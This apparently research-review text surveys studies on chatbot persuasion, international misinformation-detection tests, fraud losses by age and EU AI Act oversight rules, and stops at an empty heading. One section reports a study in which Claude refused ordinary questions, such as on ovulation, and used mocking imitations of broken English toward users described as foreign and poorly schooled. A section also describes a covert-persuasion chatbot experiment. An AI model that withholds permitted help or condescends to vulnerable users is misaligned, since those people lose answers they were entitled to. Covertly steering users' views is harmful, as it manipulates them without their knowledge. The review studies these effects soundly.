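People's beliefs about a chatbot's politics affect how much it persuades them. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 and instructed to remain truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief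 executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message it fell by 0.86, so the message reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The true reduction may be larger than 28%, because the researchers chose participants who had just endorsed a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have rated it lower the second time even without a conversation.

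The warning's effect did not differ clearly between Republicans and Democrats, between people with more and less trust in AI, or between people with more and less self-rated knowledge of the topic. This does not contradict the Canadian result, which concerns the effect of the chatbot itself.

People who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes related experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. Arguing back may therefore be one of the main ways people resist a chatbot. A little instruction about AI can also help protect people from political persuasion, according to *A light-touch AI literacy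 intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, though, resistance left more people with a belief that most economists consider wrong. The warning was about who had supposedly shaped the chatbot and didn't help people judge whether its arguments were sound. It made people more suspicious, but nothing suggests that they got better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

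### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, people had a conversation designed to change their mind. A chatbot that works its arguments into everyday use seems more worrying, because users have less reason to notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, posted on 26 November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

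Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points look much larger than the 9.4 points in the British experiments partly because the scales differ. On a two-answer question, a person near the middle who moves slightly to the other side counts as a full switch.

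The comparison probably overstates the open conversation's advantage somewhat, because that conversation came at the end and its effect had little time to fade. But even if only 40% of the effect remained, as in the British experiment after a month, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect.

The covert effect may have been small even if users didn't see through the chatbot. Few people may bring up economic policy while asking for recipes or help with an email, so they may have heard few of its arguments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a long political debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI persuasion works as well outside studies as inside them. Who chooses to discuss politics with a chatbot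 may therefore matter more than who is easiest to persuade.

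## How much do countries differ?

In a 2024 international test of telling true claims from false ones, the best and worst of 21 countries scored 12 percentage points apart. But national rankings change a lot from one test to another, so they are a poor guide to which populations are good at noticing AI errors. Trust in AI varies much more between countries, but trust surveys cannot show whether people in more trusting countries accept more wrong answers.

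### The Truth Quest survey

In January and February 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tested 40,765 adults on a website that looked like a social media feed (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024, *The OECD Truth Quest Survey*). Each participant saw 28 short claims, laid out as news posts with photographs, and marked each one true or false. Participants could also open more text, "like" the post or flag it. The main claims were about health, the environment and international affairs.

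On average, participants judged 60% of claims correctly. Finland scored highest (66%) and Brazil lowest (54%). Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news* reports that the United Kingdom and Norway also did well, while Colombia and Switzerland scored just above Brazil. Most countries had about 2,000 participants, so sampling chance cannot explain the 12-point gap between Finland and Brazil.

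The kind of falsehood mattered more than the topic. Participants recognised 71% of satire as false and 64% of deliberate falsehoods, but only 56% of claims that used real facts misleadingly and 54% of falsehoods passed on in good faith.

The scoring favours suspicious people, because 36 of the 54 claims behind the published results were false. Someone who saw that mixture and called everything false would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the average Finn. Finns accepted 56% of true claims, the same as the international average, so their lead comes from rejecting more of the false ones. Japanese participants scored about 62% overall but accepted only 51% of true claims. By a rough calculation, if accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims counted equally, Finland's lead over the average would shrink from 6 points to about 4, and Japan's lead of 2 points would disappear.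 People in Brazil, Colombia and the United States did better on true claims than on false ones, so the scoring lowered their results.

### AI-written claims and AI labels

GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, wrote 12 of the 54 claims, six true and six false. Participants judged 68% of these correctly. They recognised 74% of the AI's false claims as false, 10 points more than for deliberate falsehoods written by humans, and accepted 63% of its true claims, 7 points more than for true claims written by humans. The gap between AI and human falsehoods ranged from 4 points in Ireland to 18 in France.

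This doesn't show that AI-written falsehoods are easier to spot in general. Participants correctly judged 77% of the AI's claims about the environment and 75% of those about health. For international affairs, they judged only 53% correctly, about 5 points lower than for human-written claims. Each topic had only four AI-written claims, so one or two unusually easy ones could produce such differences. Lesher and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4's safeguards may have made its falsehoods less convincing.

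To test the effect of labels, the last claim was always true and written by a human, but carried the label "Text generated by artificial intelligence". Overall, 55% of participants called it true, compared with 56% for true claims without a label. Among people who expected AI to improve their lives, 59% called the labelled claim true, compared with 52% of those who disagreed. In Finland, the figures were 69% and 48%.

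Lesher and colleagues attribute this difference to the label, because the two groups had nearly the same overall score (59% and 60%). But people who like AI may be more inclined to answer "true" to any claim, and similar overall scores don't rule this out. Comparing the two groups on unlabelled true claims would show whether they are. The experiment also cannot show whether labels help people catch AI falsehoods, since every labelled claim was true.

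### Confidence without skill

Before seeing any claims, participants said how confident they were that they could recognise false content online. Confident participants scored 61%, and the rest scored 60%. Lesher and colleagues found no relationship between confidence and score in any of the 21 countries. Adults under 25 were 18 percentage points more likely to feel confident than those over 65, although scores rose slightly with age. Japan was the only country where fewer than half of participants felt confident, yet its participants scored above average.

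In the portrait experiment, by contrast, more confident people did better, but they rated their confidence only after the test. People's answers to a general question asked in advance seem to reflect their self-image more than their skill. This is a problem for international surveys that ask people how well they understand AI.

### Trust and self-rated ability in 47 countries

The largest such survey here is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and compares advanced economies with emerging ones such as India, Brazil and Nigeria.

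| Share of people who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Are willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
| Have had any AI training | 32% | 50% |
| Report at least moderate knowledge of AI | 46% | 64% |
| Believe they can use AI effectively | 51% | 74% |
| Know that common technologies use AI | 61% | 70% |

Willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Differences between countries in trust, use and self-rated literacy remained after adjusting for age and education.

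The higher self-ratings do not show that people in emerging economies are better at catching AI errors. The researchers asked participants whether they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses, but didn't give them any to evaluate. People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with any survey statement. The last row of the table comes from the only AI knowledge question that had correct answers, which asked whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. The gap on this question was 9 points, compared with 23 for self-rated ability. Even this question is a flawed test, because all three technologies use AI, so anyone who always answered "yes" would get full marks.

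Similarly, people who trust AI more do not necessarily trust it too much. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how willing they were to rely on AI output and share information with AI systems, but did not show them any errors. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), they suggest that AI may offer greater relative benefits to people in emerging economies. People who get a lot of accurate help from a system have good reason to trust it.

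Shaw and Nave found that more trusting people were much more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers, but they compared individuals solving the same puzzles with the same chatbot. The same pattern may not hold between countries. Norway, for example, is one of the more trusting advanced economies and was near the top in Truth Quest. To measure over-trust, researchers would have to give people in each country the same mix of right and wrong answers. Even if people in two countries over-trusted chatbots equally, one group could make more mistakes, because chatbots can be less accurate for users of some nationalities.

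A country's trust in AI can also change quickly. In the 17 countries that the team had surveyed in late 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years. In Japan, it fell from 43% to 21%.

### Workers who don't check

Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees how they used AI at work. Of those surveyed, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it: 24% only "rarely" and 42% at least sometimes. The 66% figure does not distinguish between workers who skipped the check on a party invitation and those who skipped it on a contract. More than half (56%) said they had made mistakes because of AI.

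Employees who trusted AI more reported less critical checking, while those who rated their AI literacy higher reported more. The finding on trust fits the puzzle experiments. The finding on literacy is weaker evidence, because people who say they are good at evaluating AI answers will probably also say they do it. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% compared with 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%). Trained employees use AI more often, but this did not fully explain their higher rate of reported misuse.

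### AI-made media in three countries

Two older experiments tested people in different countries. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) tested people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022, with 2,609 participants left after unreliable responses were removed. Each participant saw or heard 30 voice clips, 30 news texts or 32 portraits and judged whether each item was AI-generated. Half of the items were, made by systems that are now long out of date (Tacotron 2 for speech, GPT-3 for text and StyleGAN2 for faces).

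| Average accuracy | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Faces | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| News texts | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

Nearly all these scores are close to what guessing would produce. The highest score, for German voices, may be due to lower-quality clips, which sounded more robotic to the researchers than those in the other languages.

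Countries differed more in response bias than in accuracy. Americans judged 78% of the machine-made faces to be real, compared with 61% among Chinese participants. But the Chinese participants also accepted only 61% of the real faces, compared with 74% among Americans, so their greater suspicion barely improved their overall accuracy. A test containing only fakes would have made the Chinese participants look much more accurate than the Americans.

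### False claims about COVID-19 in 16 countries

The other experiment, run before April 2022, concerned headlines about the pandemic and involved no AI. For *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues recruited 34,286 social media users and asked 8,527 of them to rate the accuracy of ten true and ten false headlines. The headlines came from the same set of 45 in every country, which makes countries easier to compare than if people had rated local news.

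Participants in the United Kingdom were best at telling true headlines from false ones, and those in India were worst. Indians believed the false headlines more than twice as much as Britons did. Ratings of true headlines varied much less between countries, so the national differences came mainly from belief in false ones.

Brazil ranked second of the 16 countries but last of 21 in Truth Quest, at least two years later. The scoring explains little of this reversal, since Brazil would still have done badly in Truth Quest if true and false claims had counted equally. The choice of topic is a more likely reason, because Truth Quest left out COVID-19, about which people everywhere had heard many claims and corrections. The participants also differed, as Arechar and colleagues included only social media users.

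Several traits predicted discernment in all 16 countries. People did better if they scored higher on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, said they enjoyed thinking things through, or paid closer attention to the survey. They also did better if they considered accuracy important when sharing posts, valued democracy, or believed political opinions should rest on evidence rather than a party's position. For each of these traits, people one standard deviation above average separated true from false headlines by about 3 to 5 more points on a 100-point scale. University education had a smaller association, about 1.6 points, and younger people did slightly worse on average.

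This matches the American headline experiments, in which analytical thinking also mattered more than schooling. Frank and colleagues found that scores on such puzzles were related to accuracy with AI-made media, though they pooled their three countries for this estimate. In the COVID-19 experiment, the link was stronger in less corrupt and less collectivist countries, so analytical thinking may protect people more in some countries than in others.

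Two ways of improving what people share also worked in most countries. Prompting people to consider accuracy had about twice the average effect of giving them four short tips on digital literacy, but the prompt's benefit varied considerably between countries, while the tips' benefit did not. The prompt helped most where people were much better at judging headlines than at choosing which ones to share.

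### What could explain the national gaps?

Better schools might explain why some countries score higher. Lesher and colleagues compared Truth Quest scores with results from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, and found no significant correlation. But with only 21 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant, so a moderate one could easily be missed. Also, PISA tests 15-year-olds, whereas most Truth Quest participants left school long ago. Within most countries, people with the least education did worst and those with the most did best.

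Media habits fit the rankings better. Countries where more people get news from social media tended to have lower scores, and people who trusted such news "a lot" scored 54%, compared with 62% for those who didn't trust it at all. Some of that difference may be response bias, since people who trust the news probably answer "true" more often and most of the claims were false. Switzerland is a clear exception to the pattern. It came third from last even though, according to Swissinfo, it has a strong public broadcaster and only 37% of people there get news from social media, compared with 51% in Brazil.

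Language may also explain some of the differences. The OECD team tested the claims in English on Americans before translating them, which might have favoured English speakers. But the United States finished in the bottom third and the United Kingdom near the top, so any advantage was small. Poor translation could still have lowered some scores. France and Switzerland, which has many French speakers, tied for last on deliberate falsehoods at 55%. Comparing French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss participants would show whether the French wording lowered scores.

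The choice of claims is a more general problem. To be fair to every country, the team removed claims about the countries in the survey and their close partners, so following their own country's affairs closely did little to raise people's scores. Two communication researchers told Swissinfo that the national differences were too small to emphasise, and criticised the OECD for not disclosing the claims.

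Suppose a claim is typically 10 points easier or harder in a given country than its overall score suggests. A different set of about 40 claims could then move the gap between two countries by roughly 4 points in either direction. That could reorder most of the countries between Finland and Brazil, but it would not close the gap between those two.

Online samples probably make the gaps between countries look too small. Truth Quest matched its participants to each population on age, gender and region, and adjusted for education and income, but it reached only people who were online and had joined a survey panel. Where many poor people lack internet access, those who take part are likely to be better educated than the general public. In the study by Frank and colleagues, 67% of Chinese participants had a high level of education, compared with 32% in Germany, and fewer than 3% were over 64, compared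 with 26% in Germany. Arechar and colleagues also had unusually educated samples in some countries. The 24-country headline test is even less suitable for ranking nations because its participants were self-selected volunteers.

A newer comparison avoids one of these problems. Chan, Vaccari and Yamamoto (2026), in *Cognitive Drivers of Misinformation Belief and Sharing on Social Media*, showed people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong five factual and five false posts, so calling everything false gave no advantage.

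### Differences within countries

Scores differ as much between some groups within a country as they do between countries. In Truth Quest, Americans aged 18 to 34 scored 53% and those over 45 scored 61%, a gap as wide as the one between Switzerland and Finland. In the United Kingdom, people who trusted news on social media a lot scored 14 points lower than those who didn't trust it at all, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest national averages. The richest and poorest fifths of households were 5 to 6 points apart in France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States, but less than 1 point apart in Japan and Poland.

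Individuals vary more than these groups do, although much of the variation in short tests is luck. In the three-country experiment, accuracy on faces had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points within each country, and guessing alone would produce about 9. Without luck, the standard deviation would be roughly 6 to 8 points, while the best and worst national averages were 4 points apart. For news texts, where almost everyone was guessing, the standard deviation without luck would be roughly 2 to 5 points, and the national averages were 3 points apart.

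If individual Truth Quest scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, a randomly chosen participant from Finland would outscore one from Brazil about three times in four and one from Switzerland about two times in three.

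## Do the harms fall on the people who detect errors least?

Older Americans lose far more money to fraud than younger ones, mainly because each loss is larger, not because they are scammed more often. Nobody knows how much of that fraud involves AI. Chatbots may add a different inequality. One leading model of 2024 gave worse answers to users who seemed foreign and poorly educated, and such users may also find the answers harder to check. There is no direct evidence that people who do badly on detection tests go on to suffer greater losses.

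### Four factors

A person's expected loss from AI errors is roughly the product of four numbers:

expected loss = errors met × chance of accepting each one × loss per accepted error × share not recovered

Detection tests measure only how many errors people accept. Suppose that Group A makes up 80% of a population and Group B the other 20%. Everyone encounters 100 errors and recovers none of their losses, but people in Group B accept twice as many errors as people in Group A and lose four times as much on each one they accept.

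| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 80% | 20% |
| Errors accepted, out of 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Loss per accepted error | 50 | 200 |
| Loss per person | 500 | 4,000 |
| Share of total loss | 33% | 67% |

The gap in detection is twofold, but members of Group B lose eight times as much each as members of Group A. Group B is a fifth of the population and bears two thirds of the total loss. Most of this disparity comes from Group B's higher stakes. If Group B detected errors as well as Group A, its members would still lose 2,000 each and bear half of the total.

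Weak detection can increase the size of a loss as well as the chance of having one. Someone who sends a fake investment company the same sum every month, and has a 20% chance each month of realising the company is fake, will make five payments on average. With a 10% chance, they will make ten.

### How often and how much older Americans lose

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received about a million complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The figures by age in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) cover crime with and without AI.

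| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
| 20s | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30s | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40s | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50s | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Another 219,000 complaints did not include an age. People aged 60 and over filed 1.8 times as many complaints as people in their 20s, but the United States has nearly twice as many people in the older group, so the two groups had similar complaint rates per person. The older group lost almost eight times as much per complaint.

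Many complaints to the FBI involve no loss, so they don't show how often people lose money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counts fraud reports that mention a loss separately. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) says that the FTC received 469,597 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2025, and that about 123,000 of these (26%) mentioned a loss. The FTC found that 38% of people of all ages who reported a fraud in 2024 had lost money. Its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) also concludes that older adults reported losing money at lower rates than younger adults.

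When older people do lose money, they lose more. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the median reported loss in 2024 was $417 for people in their 20s, $1,000 for those in their 70s and more than $1,600 for those aged 80 and over. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*, which uses FTC data for Illinois in 2025, shows that the contrast is sharpest between the youngest and oldest people. Of the people aged 19 and under who reported a fraud, 41.5% had lost money, with a median loss of $129. Of those aged 80 and over, 16.0% had lost money, with a median loss of $1,500.

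Older Americans therefore differ from Group B, whose members both accept more errors and lose more on each one. But a low rate of loss among people who report fraud is poor evidence that they are good at noticing it, because older adults file many more reports than younger adults about scams that cost them nothing. If a younger person deletes a fake bank message and an older person reports one, both have spotted the scam, but only the older person's report lowers their group's loss rate.

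Most victims also never complain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The agency therefore has to estimate unreported losses, and its estimates of older adults' true losses in 2025 range from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

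Age differences in reported losses also depend on the type of scam. In 2024, people aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to fake technical support, but much less likely to report losing it to online shopping fraud. A single figure for how easily older people are deceived would hide this difference, just as a single detection score would hide that they are worse than younger people at spotting AI portraits but not at spotting false headlines.

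### A few very large losses

Only 6% of the older victims in the FTC's 2025 data lost $100,000 or more, but they accounted for 70% of the group's losses. Losses averaged about $310,000 among these 6,769 people and less than $8,000 among the rest. In 2024, older adults were nearly twice as likely as younger ones to report a six-figure loss, adjusted for population size.

Such a loss can build up over many payments. According to the FBI, victims of a typical cryptocurrency investment scam see fake profits on a fake trading platform and are offered loans so that they can invest more. When they try to withdraw their money, the scammers demand taxes and fees. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of these scams in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. The FBI was looking for people it could still warn, so this is not the rate for all victims, but it does show that some people stay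 deceived long after the first payment, when noticing the fraud could still save them a lot of money. The official figures do not show whether older victims take longer to notice.

### How much of the fraud involves AI?

In 2025, the FBI recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for everyone else.

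These numbers depend on victims noticing or suspecting AI. A grandmother who never doubts that she heard her grandson's voice will not report a voice clone. The people worst at recognising AI are therefore the most likely to be missing from the count, so it is a poor measure of whether they suffer most. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mentioned AI. They may encounter less AI fraud than younger people or recognise less of it.

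The FBI reports that victims linked AI to only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and concludes that many victims do not realise how much scammers use it. This is plausible, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, from the Consumer Federation of America, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025. That is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure for AI fraud, and the Federation's estimate for all online crime is also about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The Federation thus seems to have assumed that victims report AI fraud as often as other online crimes, so its larger estimate adds little to the FBI's.

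Recognising artificial faces and voices would prevent only some of the recorded losses. Scams in which a caller pretends to be a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims just over $5 million. Investment fraud made up 71% of the losses victims linked to AI. Some of these schemes use fake celebrity videos, which a skilled viewer might spot. Others use AI to write thousands of different messages, and a victim who realises software wrote a message may still believe in the investment.

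### Getting the money back

Banks can sometimes freeze stolen money if the victim reports the theft quickly. In 2025 the FBI asked them to do so in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze 58% of the money. In the 642 cases with victims aged 60 and over, they froze 50%. These rates are not directly comparable because the total includes many businesses. Frozen money also does not always reach the victim.

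More importantly, these requests covered little of the loss. Banks froze $33 million for older victims, about 0.4% of those victims' reported losses, compared with about 5% for all other complainants. Some victims get refunds in other ways, such as from a card company. But if these requests were the only way to recover money, the last factor in the formula would be close to 1 for everybody and would add only slightly to the age gap.

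### Do poor detectors lose more?

The fraud figures show losses by age and the experiments show detection by age, so together they cannot show whether the individuals who detect badly are the ones who lose money. The best evidence linking judgment to behaviour in the same people is Lyons, King and Kaphingst's study of cancer headlines, in which people with better judgment were less likely to visit unreliable health sites. The study measured browsing but not harm.

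A better study would give the same detection tests to recent victims and to people of the same age and wealth who had refused a similar scam. Victims might have become more careful since the scam, so an even better study would test a large group in advance and wait to see who lost money. Six-figure losses are so rare that this study would have to rely mostly on small ones.

There is less evidence on education than on age. The FBI report breaks losses down by age and state but not by education, so it cannot show whether the people who did worst on the MIST headline test also lose the most to fraud.

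### Worse answers for some users

Chatbots can make more errors for some groups of people than for others, because they adjust their answers to what they know about the user. The formula so far leaves out this difference. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small model Llama 3-8B on 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question, and also asked every question without one for comparison.

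In one of their experiments, the biographies came in pairs that gave the user a different education but the same hobbies and other details. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Description of user | Claude, science | Claude, misconceptions | GPT-4, science | GPT-4, misconceptions | Llama 3, science | Llama 3, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 44.1 |
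| American, well educated | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 79.9 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| Iranian, well educated | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 48.4 |
| American, little schooling | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| Iranian, little schooling | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy on science fell by 26 percentage points for the Iranian with little schooling, but by less than 1 point for the well-educated Iranian. GPT-4 performed nearly the same for all four users. Llama 3 did worse on science with any biography than with none, and worse for the well-educated American than for the one with little schooling, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of education.

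The other experiments gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. All three models were less accurate on misconceptions when the biography suggested that English was not the user's first language, and accuracy fell most when the user also had little schooling. In a second set of biographies, GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points on science for users with little education. Claude did better on misconceptions for well-educated Chinese users than with no biography, so being foreign was not always a disadvantage. Claude also did about 2 points worse on average for well-educated women than for men with the same biographies apart from the name.

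Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language, such as imitations of broken English, in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users. A refusal is less likely to mislead people than a wrong answer, because they can see that they did not get an answer, but it still leaves them without help.

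When people get more wrong answers and also catch a smaller share of them, the two disadvantages multiply. Claude failed to correctly answer 5.9% of science questions for the well-educated American and 8.3% for the one with little schooling, or 1.4 times as many. Refusals don't explain this gap, since Claude refused both about 3% of the time. If the user with less schooling also followed twice as large a share of the wrong answers, they would end up with about 2.8 times as many mistakes. The doubling is an assumption, because the experiments on over-trust did not compare people by schooling.

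It is also uncertain how much of this happens to real users today. The biographies were caricatures, and few people tell a chatbot about their village and their lack of schooling. A chatbot could pick up similar information from spelling or from a memory of earlier conversations, but the experiment tested neither. MIT News' *Study* (2026) describes the results as applying to leading AI models, but all three models tested date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4's results suggest that the problem is not inevitable. To find out whether it persists, researchers would need to repeat the test on current models, preferably with questions written by real people with different levels of English and schooling.

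### Health advice

Wrong medical advice can cause irreversible harm. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, describes a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT repeatedly told him his symptoms were harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. People around him urged him to go to hospital, but he stayed at home for weeks, and on 13 July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs). One lawsuit cannot show how common such cases are. But if the account is right, other people noticed the error and still could not persuade him, because he trusted the chatbot more than he trusted them.

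The article also cites a 2025 experiment by Shekar and colleagues in which many people rated AI-generated medical answers as at least as trustworthy as doctors' answers. The experiment measured trust, and people who trust an answer may still see a doctor before acting on it.

Older people have more health questions on average, so a given error rate would affect them more often, and delayed treatment may also be more dangerous for them. These are reasons to expect greater harm to older users, even though, as Yarza Navarro-Schär notes, it is still unclear whether they are more likely to accept a wrong answer.

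The experiment with invented biographies gives a little evidence about schooling. Claude refused to tell a less educated foreign user which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, but answered the same question correctly for other users. The topics it avoided with such users included female health and anatomy. People who cannot easily get this information elsewhere would lose the most from these refusals.

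### If nearly everyone misses good fakes

The gap between groups matters less if hardly anyone can detect the errors. Suppose better fakes raise the share of errors that people accept from 10% to 80% in Group A and from 20% to 90% in Group B. The average loss per person across the population rises from 1,200 to 6,800. People in Group A now lose 4,000 each, as much as people in Group B lost before.

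Bringing Group B up to Group A's level of detection would prevent as much loss as in the original example, because the gap is still 10 percentage points. But that saving is now only 6% of the total loss, down from a third. A measure that helped everyone, such as a bank delaying large transfers to new recipients, would probably do more good than lessons for Group B.

This objection is strong for AI-written text, which people on average judge little better than chance, but weaker for the 2025 portraits, which younger adults judged well and people in their 60s much less well. Harm can remain unequal even where nobody can detect the fakes. In the new example, Group B still loses 4.5 times as much per person as Group A, almost entirely because its members have more at stake.

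### What distrust costs

The formula includes the harm from accepting wrong answers but not the benefit lost by rejecting right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 answers right, and a user gains 10 points by following a right answer and loses 50 by following a wrong one. Someone who follows every answer gains 700 points. Someone who distrusts the chatbot and follows a random half of its answers gains only 350 on average. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, following more of the advice was also associated with better decisions.

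The result changes when mistakes do more harm. If each wrong answer causes a loss of 200, the person who follows everything loses 50 overall and the sceptic loses 25. Blind trust may therefore be reasonable for recipes but not for chest pain. People may not adjust their trust to the stakes this finely, because research that Yarza Navarro-Schär cites has found that they often trust an AI too little after it makes an error. Someone who catches a chatbot in one mistake may then give up help that would have done far more good than the mistake did harm.

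### Larger stakes for the wealthy and the expert

Older Americans lose more to fraud than younger ones, and their greater wealth could explain much of the gap. Baby Boomers, now aged about 62 to 80, hold roughly 51% of American wealth (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). People aged 60 and over reported 46% of the losses in FBI complaints that gave an age. Relative to their wealth, older Americans as a group do not seem to lose unusually much.

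Dollar losses understate the harm to people with little money, because a poor household may suffer more from losing $500 than a rich one from losing $50,000. Retired people also have little time to earn back what they lose. Dollar losses understate the harm of sextortion too, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures. People in their 20s made 22,061 sextortion complaints to the FBI in 2025, more than any other age group, but reported losing an average of only about $330.

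Wealthier and better educated people may also encounter more scams. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* cites the company's own research, which found the highest exposure to scams among younger, affluent and college-educated consumers. If so, some of the people who do best on headline tests have more chances to be deceived, and could lose a lot of money even if they are rarely fooled.

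Professional responsibility can also increase the harm from a missed error. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to trick an employee into transferring money. The average loss per complaint in 2025 was about $123,000, roughly six times the average for all online crime. Victims linked only about 1% of these losses to AI, so the figure mainly shows how much money can depend on one person's judgment. An accountant may be much better than most people at spotting false invoices and still cause a greater loss by missing one.

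## Does uneven detection weaken oversight that relies on many people?

Differences in skill alone do not weaken oversight that relies on many people. A group of five with very different abilities usually catches more errors than five equally skilled people, if the average skill is the same. Oversight suffers when people who are bad at spotting errors are concentrated in the same places, when everybody misses the same errors, or when nobody acts on the errors that people report. There is evidence for each problem, though much of it concerns misleading posts in general rather than AI errors alone.

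### Who does the checking?

In distributed oversight, many separate people find and report AI errors. Chatbot companies learn of some wrong answers from user reports. Employers let AI draft letters and reports if a worker approves the result, but two thirds of employees in Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Social media companies ask volunteers to correct misleading posts, some of which contain AI-made pictures or text.

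The European Union has also made human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14 of its AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended up to 27 July 2026), companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and being aware of the bias may not be enough. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people often followed a chatbot that they had correctly rated as unreliable.

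The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these oversight duties apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, according to the law firm Steptoe, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also softened a related duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

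### When one alarm is enough

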